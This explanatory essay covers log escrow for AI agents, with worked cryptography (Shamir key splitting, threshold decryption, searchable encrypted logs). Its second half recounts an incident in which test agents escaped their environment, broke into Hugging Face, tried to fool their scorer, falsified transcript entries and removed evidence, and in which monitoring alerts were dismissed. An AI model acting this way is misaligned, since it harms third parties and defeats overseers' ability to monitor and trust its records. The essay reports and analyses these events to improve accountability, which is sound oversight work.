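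Services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A legal mandate could change that, as could payment schemes that settle only with services that issue receipts. The computation is fast enough not to hinder adoption. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the time to send it to a public log.

### Agent Flight Recorder

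*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves the recording to the operator but offers much finer control over who can read what. For each event, it saves the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, and which sources the agent had consulted. It omits the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. In the bank's case, the record could include the invoice if the agent fetched it with a tool, but an investigator would have to infer why the agent obeyed it.

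The recorder encrypts the full contents of each event and stores them separately from a small record of the event. This record holds a fingerprint and some readable details, such as the time and the tool's name. The recorder groups these records into batches, typically of 100. Within each batch, it combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the bank prove that an event belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying about seven other fingerprints. The recorder then links the batch's final fingerprint to the previous batch's and posts it to a public blockchain, which acts as the witness.

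Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions to test which safeguards would expose the changes. A plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final entry, which no later entry depended on. The Merkle tree exposed changes there too. Only the blockchain exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two consistent histories and shows them to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that other kinds of witness may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on a neutral auditor in advance. An escrow contract already names a neutral party, so the custodian could hold the batch fingerprints and the blockchain would add little.

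The encryption keys form a hierarchy:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch identifier)

event key = HKDF(batch key, event identifier)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another. Anyone with a batch key can calculate all the event keys below it, but an event key can't be used to calculate the batch key or any other event key. To show an auditor three events out of a thousand, the bank gives the auditor those three event keys. The auditor decrypts the events and checks them against the posted fingerprints. Revealing only some of the records in this way is called selective disclosure.

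It works only while the bank cooperates and nobody demands more. If a court compels the bank to hand over a batch key, that key opens the whole batch, and the master secret opens everything. Someone also has to choose the three events, and an outsider who can see only times, tool names and similar details must use those to choose or trust the bank's choice.

The measured overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The slowest one per cent took at least about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was preparing a blockchain transaction. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, posting fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

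These figures come mostly from synthetic workloads. The only real data were 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, none of which involved a human approval or a delegated task. The researchers compared five configurations, none of which adds encryption, so the figures apparently exclude encryption overhead. They also did not test a rival design without a blockchain. They exclude completeness from their goals because an action that bypasses the recorder goes unrecorded. Special hardware could help prove that every tool call passed through the recorder, but they leave that to future work.

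### Deleting records by destroying keys

The Agent Flight Recorder relies on cryptographic erasure, in which the operator destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. It does so because removing an entry breaks a hash chain, and nobody can remove entries from a public blockchain. This method would suit escrow, because a custodian may have backups that it can't easily find and wipe.

The key hierarchy makes it harder to delete a single event. Destroying an event key doesn't delete the event while the batch key survives, because software can derive the event key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or re-encrypt the batch key material. But their formula can also recreate the batch key from the master secret. To delete one customer's event permanently, the bank would have to save the other batch keys and the keys to the remaining events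 in that batch, then destroy both the batch key and the master secret. Giving each event an independent random key would avoid this, but the bank would have many more keys to store and protect. Either way, an auditor who had already received the event key could still read the event.

It is also uncertain whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone can link the remaining metadata to a person. The time, the tool's name and the event's fingerprint all remain after the key is destroyed. The recorder computes that fingerprint from the unencrypted contents, so someone who guessed the contents exactly could use it to confirm the guess. Destroying the key may therefore not fulfill a bank's promise to delete logs after two years.

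The other two designs make deletion even harder. Emirdag forbids the custodian to delete records it has admitted, but leaves the custodian to work out how to handle erasure requests. In Sello, all of an owner's receipts depend on a single long-term key, so destroying that key to delete one receipt would make the rest unreadable too.

### What each design needs to become an escrow

| Design | Readable content | Keys held by others | Release rules |
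|---|---|---|---|
| Emirdag's draft | Add the full log in encrypted form, including the invoice | Give the decryption keys to someone other than the bank or the custodian; the draft's own keys only sign records | Define the triggers and who judges a request; the draft says only that access must be permissioned and limited to a purpose |
| Notarized Agents | Add the operator's log, since receipts hold mostly fingerprints | Add a second key holder, which would also protect against loss of the owner's key | Say when the second key holder may decrypt |
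| Agent Flight Recorder | Place a copy of the encrypted contents with a custodian, and add the model's reasoning if investigators need it | Move the master secret, or a copy of it, out of the bank's sole control | Say who selects the events and when the key holder must release their keys |

The three designs could be combined. The bank would deposit its encrypted log with a custodian that issues receipts, and the payment network would supply a second record that the bank did not write. After the log was released, an investigator could check the invoice in it against the fingerprint that the custodian accepted at the time. Until then, the custodian could not tell what the log contained, which is a problem for the worked example that follows.

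The release rules would take the most negotiation. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the disclosure policy, and how the contents are stored, to a separate agreement between the operator and its counterparties or regulator. For the bank, that agreement would be the escrow contract, which would have to name a key holder whom both the bank and its customers trust not to read the contents before the rules allow it.

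## A worked example: splitting the key to one bank's agent logs

The bank and its customers may never find one key holder they all trust. They can split the key among several holders so that no holder can read the log alone. The escrow described here is hypothetical, but most of its methods are decades old.

The bank's agent pays suppliers, and the escrow contract starts well before the fraudulent invoice arrives. At the start of each day, the bank's logging software creates a new random key, splits it into five shares and sends one each to the bank's legal department, the AI provider, an audit firm, the bank's regulator and a legal trustee for the bank's customers. Any three of them can recover the key together. The software encrypts each log entry with the key and sends it within minutes to a records company, the custodian. The software deletes the key at midnight. The custodian keeps the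 encrypted logs for two years, and the bank keeps a readable copy for 30 days so that its engineers can look for faults.

The custodian stores the logs, but only the key holders have shares of the keys, and they have no copies of the logs. To read an old log, a thief would have to break into the custodian and three key holders. The custodian can safely keep backups in several places, because they are unreadable without the keys. Using a new key each day limits what any one release exposes and takes little storage. After two years, each holder has 730 shares of 32 bytes, or about 23 kilobytes.

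### How to split a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a key using a line or curve. It takes two points to determine a straight line. If the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on that line, any two holders can work out the key but one alone cannot.

Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The software picks a random slope, here 17, and calculates each share from

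f(x) = 42 + 17x (modulo 97)

"Modulo 97" means dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The shares are f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93. The holders of 59 and 93 can see that the line rises by 34 over two steps, so its slope is 17 and f(0) is 59 − 17 = 42. The holders of 59 and 76 can calculate 2 × 59 − 76, which is also 42.

A holder who has only the share 59 learns nothing about the key. If the key were 10, a slope of 49 would give this share. If the key were 80, a slope of 76 would give it too, because 156 leaves a remainder of 59 when divided by 97. Each of the 97 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so more computing power doesn't help. If the scheme used ordinary positive numbers instead of remainders, the holder would know that the key was no larger than 59.

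A 3-of-5 rule needs a curve that three points determine, such as f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x². The five shares are then 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58. The first three holders recover the key by calculating 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 41 = −55 and adding 97 to get 42. Real keys are 256-bit numbers, so the software replaces 97 with a prime larger than any possible key.

Padlocks could enforce the same rule, but less conveniently. A cabinet that any three of five people could open would need ten padlocks, and each person would carry six keys. Shamir's paper begins with a textbook puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet, which takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

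### How many holders must agree

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable when a request arrives, perhaps because it has lost its shares or gone out of business, and a 2% chance per year of being compromised, for instance by a thief or a bribed employee. Both figures are illustrative, and the table applies only if the holders fail independently.

| Rule | Chance that a release fails | Chance per year that enough shares leak to open a log | Holders needed to block a release |
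|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 2% | 1 |
| 2-of-2 | 9.75% | 0.04% | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% | 3 |

Under 2-of-3, for example, a release fails if two or three holders are unavailable. The chance of this is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%. The same formula with 0.02 in place of 0.05 gives the chance of a wrongful opening.

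Requiring every holder to take part makes theft very unlikely, but one lost share then makes the log unreadable. The IACR, an academic association of cryptographers, made this mistake in its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key to the encrypted votes, and all three parts were needed. One trustee lost his, so nobody could count the votes, according to the association's statement, reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). The election was for seven posts and voting had lasted a month, according to heise online's *WTF*. The association decided to vote again under a 2-of-3 rule (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). On the assumptions above, moving from a 3-of-3 to a 2-of-3 rule cuts the chance of failure from 14.3% to 0.73%, but raises the chance of a wrongful opening from 0.0008% to 0.12%.

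Under the bank's 3-of-5 rule, any three key holders can open a log. The regulator and the customers' trustee therefore can't go through the bank's records without a third holder, and the bank and its AI provider can't keep an investigator out if the other three agree to a release.

However, the 0.12% figure holds only if the bank is no more likely than the other holders to withhold its share, and a bank under investigation has an obvious reason to do so. If the bank refuses, three of the other four holders must be available, and the chance of failure rises to 1.4%. If the provider also refuses, all three remaining holders must be available, and the chance rises to 14.3%. The contract could instead give the bank's share to a second trustee and leave the bank only a right to object.

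The risk also grows with the length of storage, because a thief could take one share in the first year and two more in the second. Over two years, the chance that enough shares leak to open a given log is 0.058%, more than seven times the one-year figure. Shamir suggests regularly replacing the shares with points on a new random curve that crosses the axis at the same key. Old shares can't be usefully combined with new ones, so replacing them after one year would reduce the two-year risk to about 0.016%. The holders can do this without recovering the key. They jointly generate a random curve that crosses the axis at zero, and each adds the curve's value at its own point to its old share. They must then destroy the old shares.

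### When several holders fail together

Suppose the audit firm and the legal trustee have the same owner, so that whatever disables or compromises one also affects the other. The 3-of-5 rule then fails exactly as often as a 2-of-3 rule, with a 0.73% chance of a failed release and a 0.12% chance of a wrongful opening. If that owner also controls the provider's share, the chances rise to 5% and 2%, the same as with a single holder.

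Shared software is harder to spot than shared ownership. Three holders might keep their shares in the same company's key-storage product. If there is a 1% chance each year of a flaw that exposes all three, the chance of a wrongful opening is at least 1%, about 130 times the figure in the table. A faulty update that deletes stored shares could also cause a failed release. The contract should specify different storage products and cloud companies as well as different holders.

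A forged request could also mislead several holders at once, because they all receive the same document. Ellison (1995), a cryptographer at the security company Trusted Information Systems, wrote that he had seen no system in which an escrow agent could know that the authorities were not tricking it. He believed he could prove that no such system was possible. Splitting the key still helps if each holder checks a request separately, for example by phoning the court on a number it already has, but not if four holders assume that the regulator has checked.

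A genuine order may be a greater risk. If all five holders were in one country, its government may be able to compel enough of them to rebuild the key, a weakness shared by China's agent-identity system. *Verifiable Partial Key Escrow* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1996) reports a common objection to key escrow, which is that an untrustworthy government could replace a trustworthy one and immediately recover everybody's keys. The key to the US government's Clipper chip was split in two, but federal agencies held both parts.

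The bank could require a key share from a foreign holder. For example, a release might need two of three domestic holders (the bank, the provider and the regulator) and one of two foreign ones (the audit firm and the trustee). On the earlier assumptions, the chance of wrongful opening falls to about 0.005%, and no domestic order can open a log by itself. But the chance of a failed release rises to about 1%, and a foreign holder may take months to decide whether to obey another country's court. The bank and the provider could also block a release together, since the regulator would be the only domestic holder left. The 3-of-5 rule prevents that, so the bank's customers would have to decide whether they worry more about the government forcing a log open or the bank helping to keep it closed.

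### Blaze's thousands of holders

Matt Blaze (1996) proposed spreading the shares far more widely. His draft *Key Escrow without Escrow Agents*, which he later expanded and renamed *Oblivious Key Escrow*, objected that an ordinary escrow company is a "fat target". It holds many clients' secrets, and a court may order it to hand them over.

In his scheme, the owner splits a key into, say, 5,000 shares, any 500 of which can recover it. The owner sends them to randomly chosen computers on the internet and destroys the list of recipients. Anyone can ask for the key, but only by broadcasting the request to the whole network, because nobody knows who has the shares. A government therefore can't quietly order 500 holders to cooperate. Recovery still works if 90% of the computers disappear. If each computer had a 2% chance of being compromised, a thief could expect to get only about 100 shares.

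Each share comes with instructions, such as to wait a week before answering. The owner can use that week to object in a digitally signed message. In an emergency, the police could go on television and ask holders to ignore the instructions. Enough holders might agree, a risk Blaze jokingly called "angry mob cryptanalysis".

Blaze did not seriously propose this as a general solution. In a mailing-list post that September, he wrote that recovering a key was moderately expensive and that distributing the shares could be very expensive. The scheme would also suit a bank badly because the bank couldn't enforce a contract against thousands of anonymous volunteers, and its regulator couldn't investigate confidentially if every request were public.

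But the waiting period and the record of requests would work with five named holders. The contract could give the bank and the trustee a week to object, unless a court orders secrecy. The custodian could publish the number of requests each year without naming the customers involved. This would not prevent secret requests, but it would make frequent ones noticeable.

### Decrypting without assembling the key

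When three holders send their shares to an investigator, the investigator's computer reconstructs the whole key for that day, which is acceptable because the key opens only one day's log. If the bank would rather not send out new shares every morning, it could use one long-term key pair for the whole contract and split the private key among the five holders. Its software would encrypt each daily key with the public key and deposit the encrypted key alongside the log.

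Anyone who assembled this private key could open every day's log. Threshold decryption avoids that risk by having the holders use their shares separately and combine only the results. A common method works with powers of a publicly known number g. Suppose the private key is 42 and the holders have the shares 59, 76 and 93 from the 2-of-3 example. The public key is g⁴². To lock a daily key, the software picks a random number r, stores c = gʳ and scrambles the daily key with (g⁴²)ʳ, which is the same as c⁴². An investigator who has c⁴² can unscramble it. The holders calculate c⁵⁹ and c⁷⁶ on their own machines, and the investigator combines them:

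(c⁵⁹)² ÷ c⁷⁶ = c¹¹⁸⁻⁷⁶ = c⁴²

Nobody has learned the number 42, and with numbers of realistic size, nobody can work back from c⁵⁹ to 59. Because the software picks a new r each day, c⁴² unlocks only one daily key. The holders can also create the private key jointly, so that no machine ever has all of it.

Threshold decryption makes deposits simpler but deletion harder. With separately split daily keys, a log becomes permanently unreadable once any three of the five holders destroy their shares for that day. With a long-term key, the holders still need their shares for other days, so to delete one day's log the custodian would have to destroy that day's locked key and every backup of it.

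The US standards agency NIST has begun work on threshold methods but has not yet started choosing standards. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited teams to submit designs, with working code and performance tests, for public analysis. The call covers threshold decryption and joint key creation. Of 60 preliminary proposals that NIST listed in November, 40 include digital signatures and only seven include public-key encryption or decryption. NIST had planned to receive full submissions by 19 October, but its project page still gave no confirmed deadline in late November. NIST expects to publish a first report in about 2027.

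A bank choosing a method now also has to consider how long the encryption will last, because a thief who copies a locked daily key can wait for better ways to attack it, even if the custodian deletes the original after two years. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow, by 2035, its public-key encryption standards that are vulnerable to quantum computers. Some replacements rely on mathematical structures called lattices, as do several of the proposals to NIST. According to Sen's *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, Anthropic published theoretical results late in 2026 that "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for current systems. Such discoveries can't weaken Shamir's splitting, because fewer shares than the required number contain no information about the key, but they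 may weaken the encrypted connections that carry the shares to the holders.

### Opening three days

Suppose the fraudulent invoice arrives on Monday 4 May. The agent pays it on Tuesday and emails a confirmation on Wednesday. The real supplier complains in July, by which time the bank has deleted its readable log. The release then uses the daily keys, each of which was split separately.

1. The customer's lawyer sends a request to all five holders and the custodian. It names the three days, gives evidence of a loss above the agreed sum, and names an independent investigator who will read the logs.
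2. Each holder checks the request against the contract. The bank has a week to object, and it does so on the ground that the logs contain other customers' data.
3. The provider, the regulator and the trustee decide that the request meets the contract's conditions. Each sends the investigator three shares, one for each day. The bank refuses and the audit firm doesn't reply.
4. The custodian sends the encrypted logs for those days, together with the fingerprints it recorded when they arrived.
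5. The investigator combines the nine shares into three daily keys, decrypts the logs and checks them against the fingerprints.

The other 727 days remain sealed. The software chose each key at random, so having the keys for 4 to 6 May doesn't help anyone work out the key for 7 May. If the lawyer needs more logs, the holders have to consider a new request.

The bank's objection is still partly valid, because each day's log includes every payment the agent made for every customer. The investigator could agree to report only on the disputed payment, but would have to look through the rest to find it. Three days of logs may also be too few. If the agent had saved the fraudster's account details from an email in April, the May logs would show it using them but not where it got them.

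### Releasing only the entries that match a search

*Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log* (Waters, Balfanz and colleagues, 2004) describes a way to open individual log entries by keyword. A trusted party, which the paper calls the audit escrow agent, can give an investigator a search key for one keyword, such as a customer's name. The investigator can then find and decrypt only the entries with that keyword.

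The design uses identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key. When the server writes an entry, it encrypts the contents with a new random key. It then encrypts that key once for each keyword, using the keyword as the public key. Only the escrow agent has the master secret needed to calculate the matching private key, which serves as the search key. The keywords are hidden too, so someone who steals the log can't tell which entries concern the same customer.

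They rejected a faster version in which the server and the escrow agent share a secret, because anyone who broke into the server could then make search keys for all of its entries. In the version they chose, the server has no secret that would unlock old entries.

Waters and colleagues tested the design on a log of database queries. On a 2.8 GHz computer of the time, encrypting an entry's key took 180 milliseconds under a new keyword and 5 milliseconds under one the server had used before. Searching took 81 milliseconds per entry, so searching a log of 100,000 entries would take over two hours. They described an index that would speed up searches but had not built it. Modern computers would be faster.

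For the bank, the software could label each entry with the customer, the supplier and the receiving account number. The investigator would receive a search key for the disputed account and never see other customers' payments. But someone has to choose the labels in advance. A search for the account number would find the payment, but it might miss an earlier email containing the fraudster's instructions if the software had not labelled it with that number. The scheme also relies on trusting a single escrow agent, though the five holders could share the master secret and create search keys jointly, much as in threshold decryption.

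A search key for a customer's name would also open that customer's entries for every day, including future ones. Davis, Monrose and Reiter (2004), in *Time-scoped searching of encrypted audit logs*, limited searches to particular periods as well as particular keywords. With their design, an investigator can also be sure that a search has found every matching record in the log. The log's owner grants the searches, however, and here the owner would be the bank, so an escrow would have to give that power to the key holders instead.

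### Deposits of noise or the wrong log

None of this helps if the deposit is worthless. The custodian can't distinguish an encrypted log from random data. A bank that wanted to hide something could deposit noise, an old log or an edited one. An honest bank could also deposit useless data by accident, for example if a software update caused its system to encrypt an empty file every day. The custodian's receipts would look normal, and nobody would find out until the first release.

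One remedy is to have an outside company encrypt the logs instead of the bank. Waters and colleagues put their logger in a proxy server, which recorded each query on its way to the database. The outside company could similarly run a gateway between the bank's agent, the model and the tools. The gateway would copy every message, encrypt it and send it to the custodian, so the bank's staff would have no chance to replace it.

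The gateway would see every message in readable form, so choosing its operator is at least as sensitive as choosing any key holder. If it broke down, the bank would have to stop paying suppliers or let the agent run unrecorded. The gateway would also miss steps inside the bank's own software, such as a filter's warning. As Waters and colleagues acknowledge, once an attacker has taken over the machine that writes a log, nobody can stop them from falsifying its future entries.

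A cheaper remedy is for the custodian to pick a past date at random each month and for the audit firm to open that day's deposited log and compare it with the payment network's records. The comparison is necessary because decryption alone would expose noise but not an edited log. The firm could also collect all five shares and check that they lie on the same curve, which would reveal a lost or faulty share while the log was still recoverable.

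Twelve tests a year would quickly expose a software fault that ruined every deposit. If one deposit in ten were bad, the tests would have a 72% chance of finding at least one within a year. But if the bank had falsified a single day, the chance would be only about 3%. Random openings are therefore a good way to find faulty software, but they would probably miss a bank that had edited the log of one disastrous payment. Each opening also reduces customers' privacy by showing the auditor a full day of their business.

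Verifiable encryption avoids that drawback. The depositor attaches a mathematical proof that the encrypted data has some stated property, and the custodian checks the proof without decrypting anything. The oldest version is used to check the key shares. Ellison recalled that a design by the cryptographer Silvio Micali let escrow agents verify that they had received the right shares without anyone learning the key. In the small example, the bank's software could publish g⁴² and g¹⁷. The holder of 93 would then check that g⁹³ equals g⁴² × (g¹⁷)³. The two are equal because 42 + 3 × 17 = 93, and a wrong share would fail the check.

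This proves that the shares combine into a key, but that key might open nothing useful. A stronger proof could show that the deposit decrypts under the right key to a file in the correct format, with a date and a chain of fingerprints that match the previous deposit. Such a proof is possible in principle, but producing one for a whole day's log could take a lot of computing. It would rule out noise, empty files and old logs, but not a well-formed log from which the bank had left out the filter's warning before encrypting it.

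## Release after an incident: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The bank's logs were opened because a supplier complained and the customer's lawyer knew which bank to ask. In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed an intrusion within days but did not know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment while taking ExploitGym, an internal test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into part of the production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The published accounts mention no outside custodian of the agents' logs, but they are detailed enough to show what one might have changed.

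### Who knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
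| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service. OpenAI shuts it down and preserves its storage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
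| 19 July | OpenAI receives a further alert, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and contacts the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack but that the model behind it was unknown. The company had already informed the police. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations were connected only on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The name of an internal OpenAI server had also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.

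OpenAI therefore received its first formal alert two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time.

### Which records survived

Hugging Face had its own platform logs and some of the agents' logs. The agents had used a computer outside both companies as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved logs from it while trying to stop the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes about 17,600 reconstructed actions over roughly 108 hours. Schneier (2026) quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

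Hugging Face says it recovered "some of the agent logs" from the outside computer, but OpenAI had far more evidence. Press reports relayed the claim that only part of the agents' logs could be retrieved, which is true of that computer but misleading as a description of all the surviving evidence.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also had a copy of the main message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

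To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Records of some of the missing activity had disappeared when test machines reset.

The fuller record also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives a similar account. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many already believed their assigned tasks were impossible. A victim's own logs can show which files an intruder opened but usually can't establish the intruder's motive.

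Outsiders also had some evidence because the agents had stored material on public websites. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, reports that a threat-monitoring firm recovered 510 files, all uploaded in less than nine hours. In September, researchers from several organisations used public traces to produce Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which reports that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and tried to remove evidence of their work. Investigators can't count on agents in future incidents to leave this much public evidence.

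### The terms of outside access

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, and the parties agreed on terms on 29 July. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and the later attack on its own infrastructure. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

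The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it gave them an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The second set was a substantial improvement, and Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness, but the investigators got it only because OpenAI was willing to run another search.

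OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They acknowledge that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

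A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested making it compulsory for incidents above a set severity.

### What escrow could have added

OpenAI preserved most of the relevant records without escrow, so escrow would mainly have provided better proof that the records were unaltered. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had changed the board materially, but they can't rule it out. If a custodian had received a fingerprint of the board each day, investigators could have checked the messages posted before the agents gained that access for changes.

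However, nobody would have listed the board in an escrow contract, because the agents had improvised it inside a service meant for something else. Under a contract covering the agents' transcripts, the deposit would have included the messages as the agents wrote them. If the software had sent each entry to the custodian within minutes, it might also have preserved some of the activity lost in the resets.

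Escrow would not have corrected false entries, because the custodian would have stored them with a valid fingerprint. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had made the record show a command or result that differed from what happened. The false entries investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with this finding unless the report is referring to different runs.

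Hugging Face would have gained more from escrow, because it had no right to see OpenAI's transcripts and had to rely on OpenAI to explain the attack. An escrow contract could have let a victim request the transcripts. But until Hugging Face connected the attack to OpenAI, it would not have known which company's deposits to ask for. One custodian serving many AI companies could have helped, especially if the searchable encryption described earlier had let the key holders authorise a search for Hugging Face's name across every company's logs.

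The investigators would also have been more independent, since they could have chosen the dates and transcripts themselves and published without OpenAI's approval, if the contract allowed it. They would still have needed OpenAI's help to understand the transcripts. In the actual investigation, they spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the datasets together.

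Escrow would probably not have been much faster. If Hugging Face had filed a request on 20 July and OpenAI had been given a week to object, as the bank was in the worked example, the logs would have become available on 27 July at the earliest. OpenAI actually gave the investigators access on the evening of 29 July.

Reading the logs took longer than getting them. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company used an open model on its own computers. An escrow contract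 should therefore say which tools an investigator may use and who pays for them.

### What escrow would have missed

OpenAI identified its own agents, disclosed their role a day later and gave investigators access the following week, so escrow was not needed to make it disclose what had happened. Storing the logs elsewhere also would not have made the on-call staff stop the run on 27 June.

An escrow limited to customer deployments would have contained nothing about the attack, because the agents involved were all in test runs. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale. The customer-held logs that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer would not have covered these runs either.

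Including internal tests would make the deposits more dangerous to hold. These transcripts contained working attack methods and other people's credentials, which a thief could use to attack someone else. OpenAI also regards some details of its models' reasoning as trade secrets. The case for splitting the keys is therefore stronger than it is for the bank's payment logs, and an investigator might have to read the records on the custodian's premises instead of taking a copy.

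### When nobody knows: the Medicare portal

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. By contrast, in a case involving OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the Australian government received a report on 10 September 2026, 84 days after the access on 18 June. OpenAI knew of the access in August.

A release can be triggered only if someone entitled to trigger it knows about the event. If the government first learned of the access from that report, it could not have asked for any logs before 10 September. OpenAI could have acted in August, but a rule that relies on the depositor would have let OpenAI decide when to act.

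The delay also affects how long a custodian must keep the logs. With a 30-day limit, a log from 18 June would have been deleted by 18 July, before OpenAI knew there was anything to investigate. The two-year period in the bank's contract would have been more than long enough.

### Who declares an incident

The parties could choose among several triggers, or use more than one.

| Trigger | Who decides | False alarms | Earliest use at Hugging Face | Earliest use in the Medicare case |
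|---|---|---|---|---|
| The depositor's own report | The depositor | Few, but it may delay or stay silent | 20 July | August |
| A victim's petition | The key holders, on the victim's evidence | Some, from mistaken or hostile petitioners | 16 July, but probably without naming OpenAI until 20 July | 10 September, if the government had not known before |
| An automated flag | Whoever sets the threshold | Probably many | 27 June | Unknown |
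| Random sampling | An auditor or the custodian | None, but it exposes innocent activity | Any time after the first deposits | Any time after the first deposits, but with little chance of success |

The depositor usually knows the most about what its agents did, but it also has the most to lose from declaring an incident. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the US computer-crime statute. A company that fears being charged may hesitate, although OpenAI declared this incident quickly.

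An automated flag would have been the earliest formal trigger. OpenAI's monitoring tool correctly raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff who reviewed it underestimated it. But OpenAI has not said how many harmless events set off similar alerts, and a custodian that opened a log after each one would soon expose a lot of confidential work. A flag could instead extend the storage period and notify an outside key holder, who would decide whether to open anything. The contract would have to stop the depositor from quietly raising the alert threshold.

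OpenAI is developing its own triggers, graded by severity, for behaviour such as attempts to escape a test environment or unauthorised coordination between agents. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says in retrospect that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under the plan, OpenAI itself would both receive the alerts and decide how to respond.

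As with the bank's monthly tests, an auditor who samples at random is far more likely to find a widespread problem than a single event. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 4% of them. An auditor who opened 50 transcripts at random would have had an 87% chance of opening at least one of theirs, but would still have had to notice the relevant passage in a very long file. If the Medicare access had left its only trace in one run among a million, a random sample of 50 would have had a 1 in 20,000 chance of including that run.

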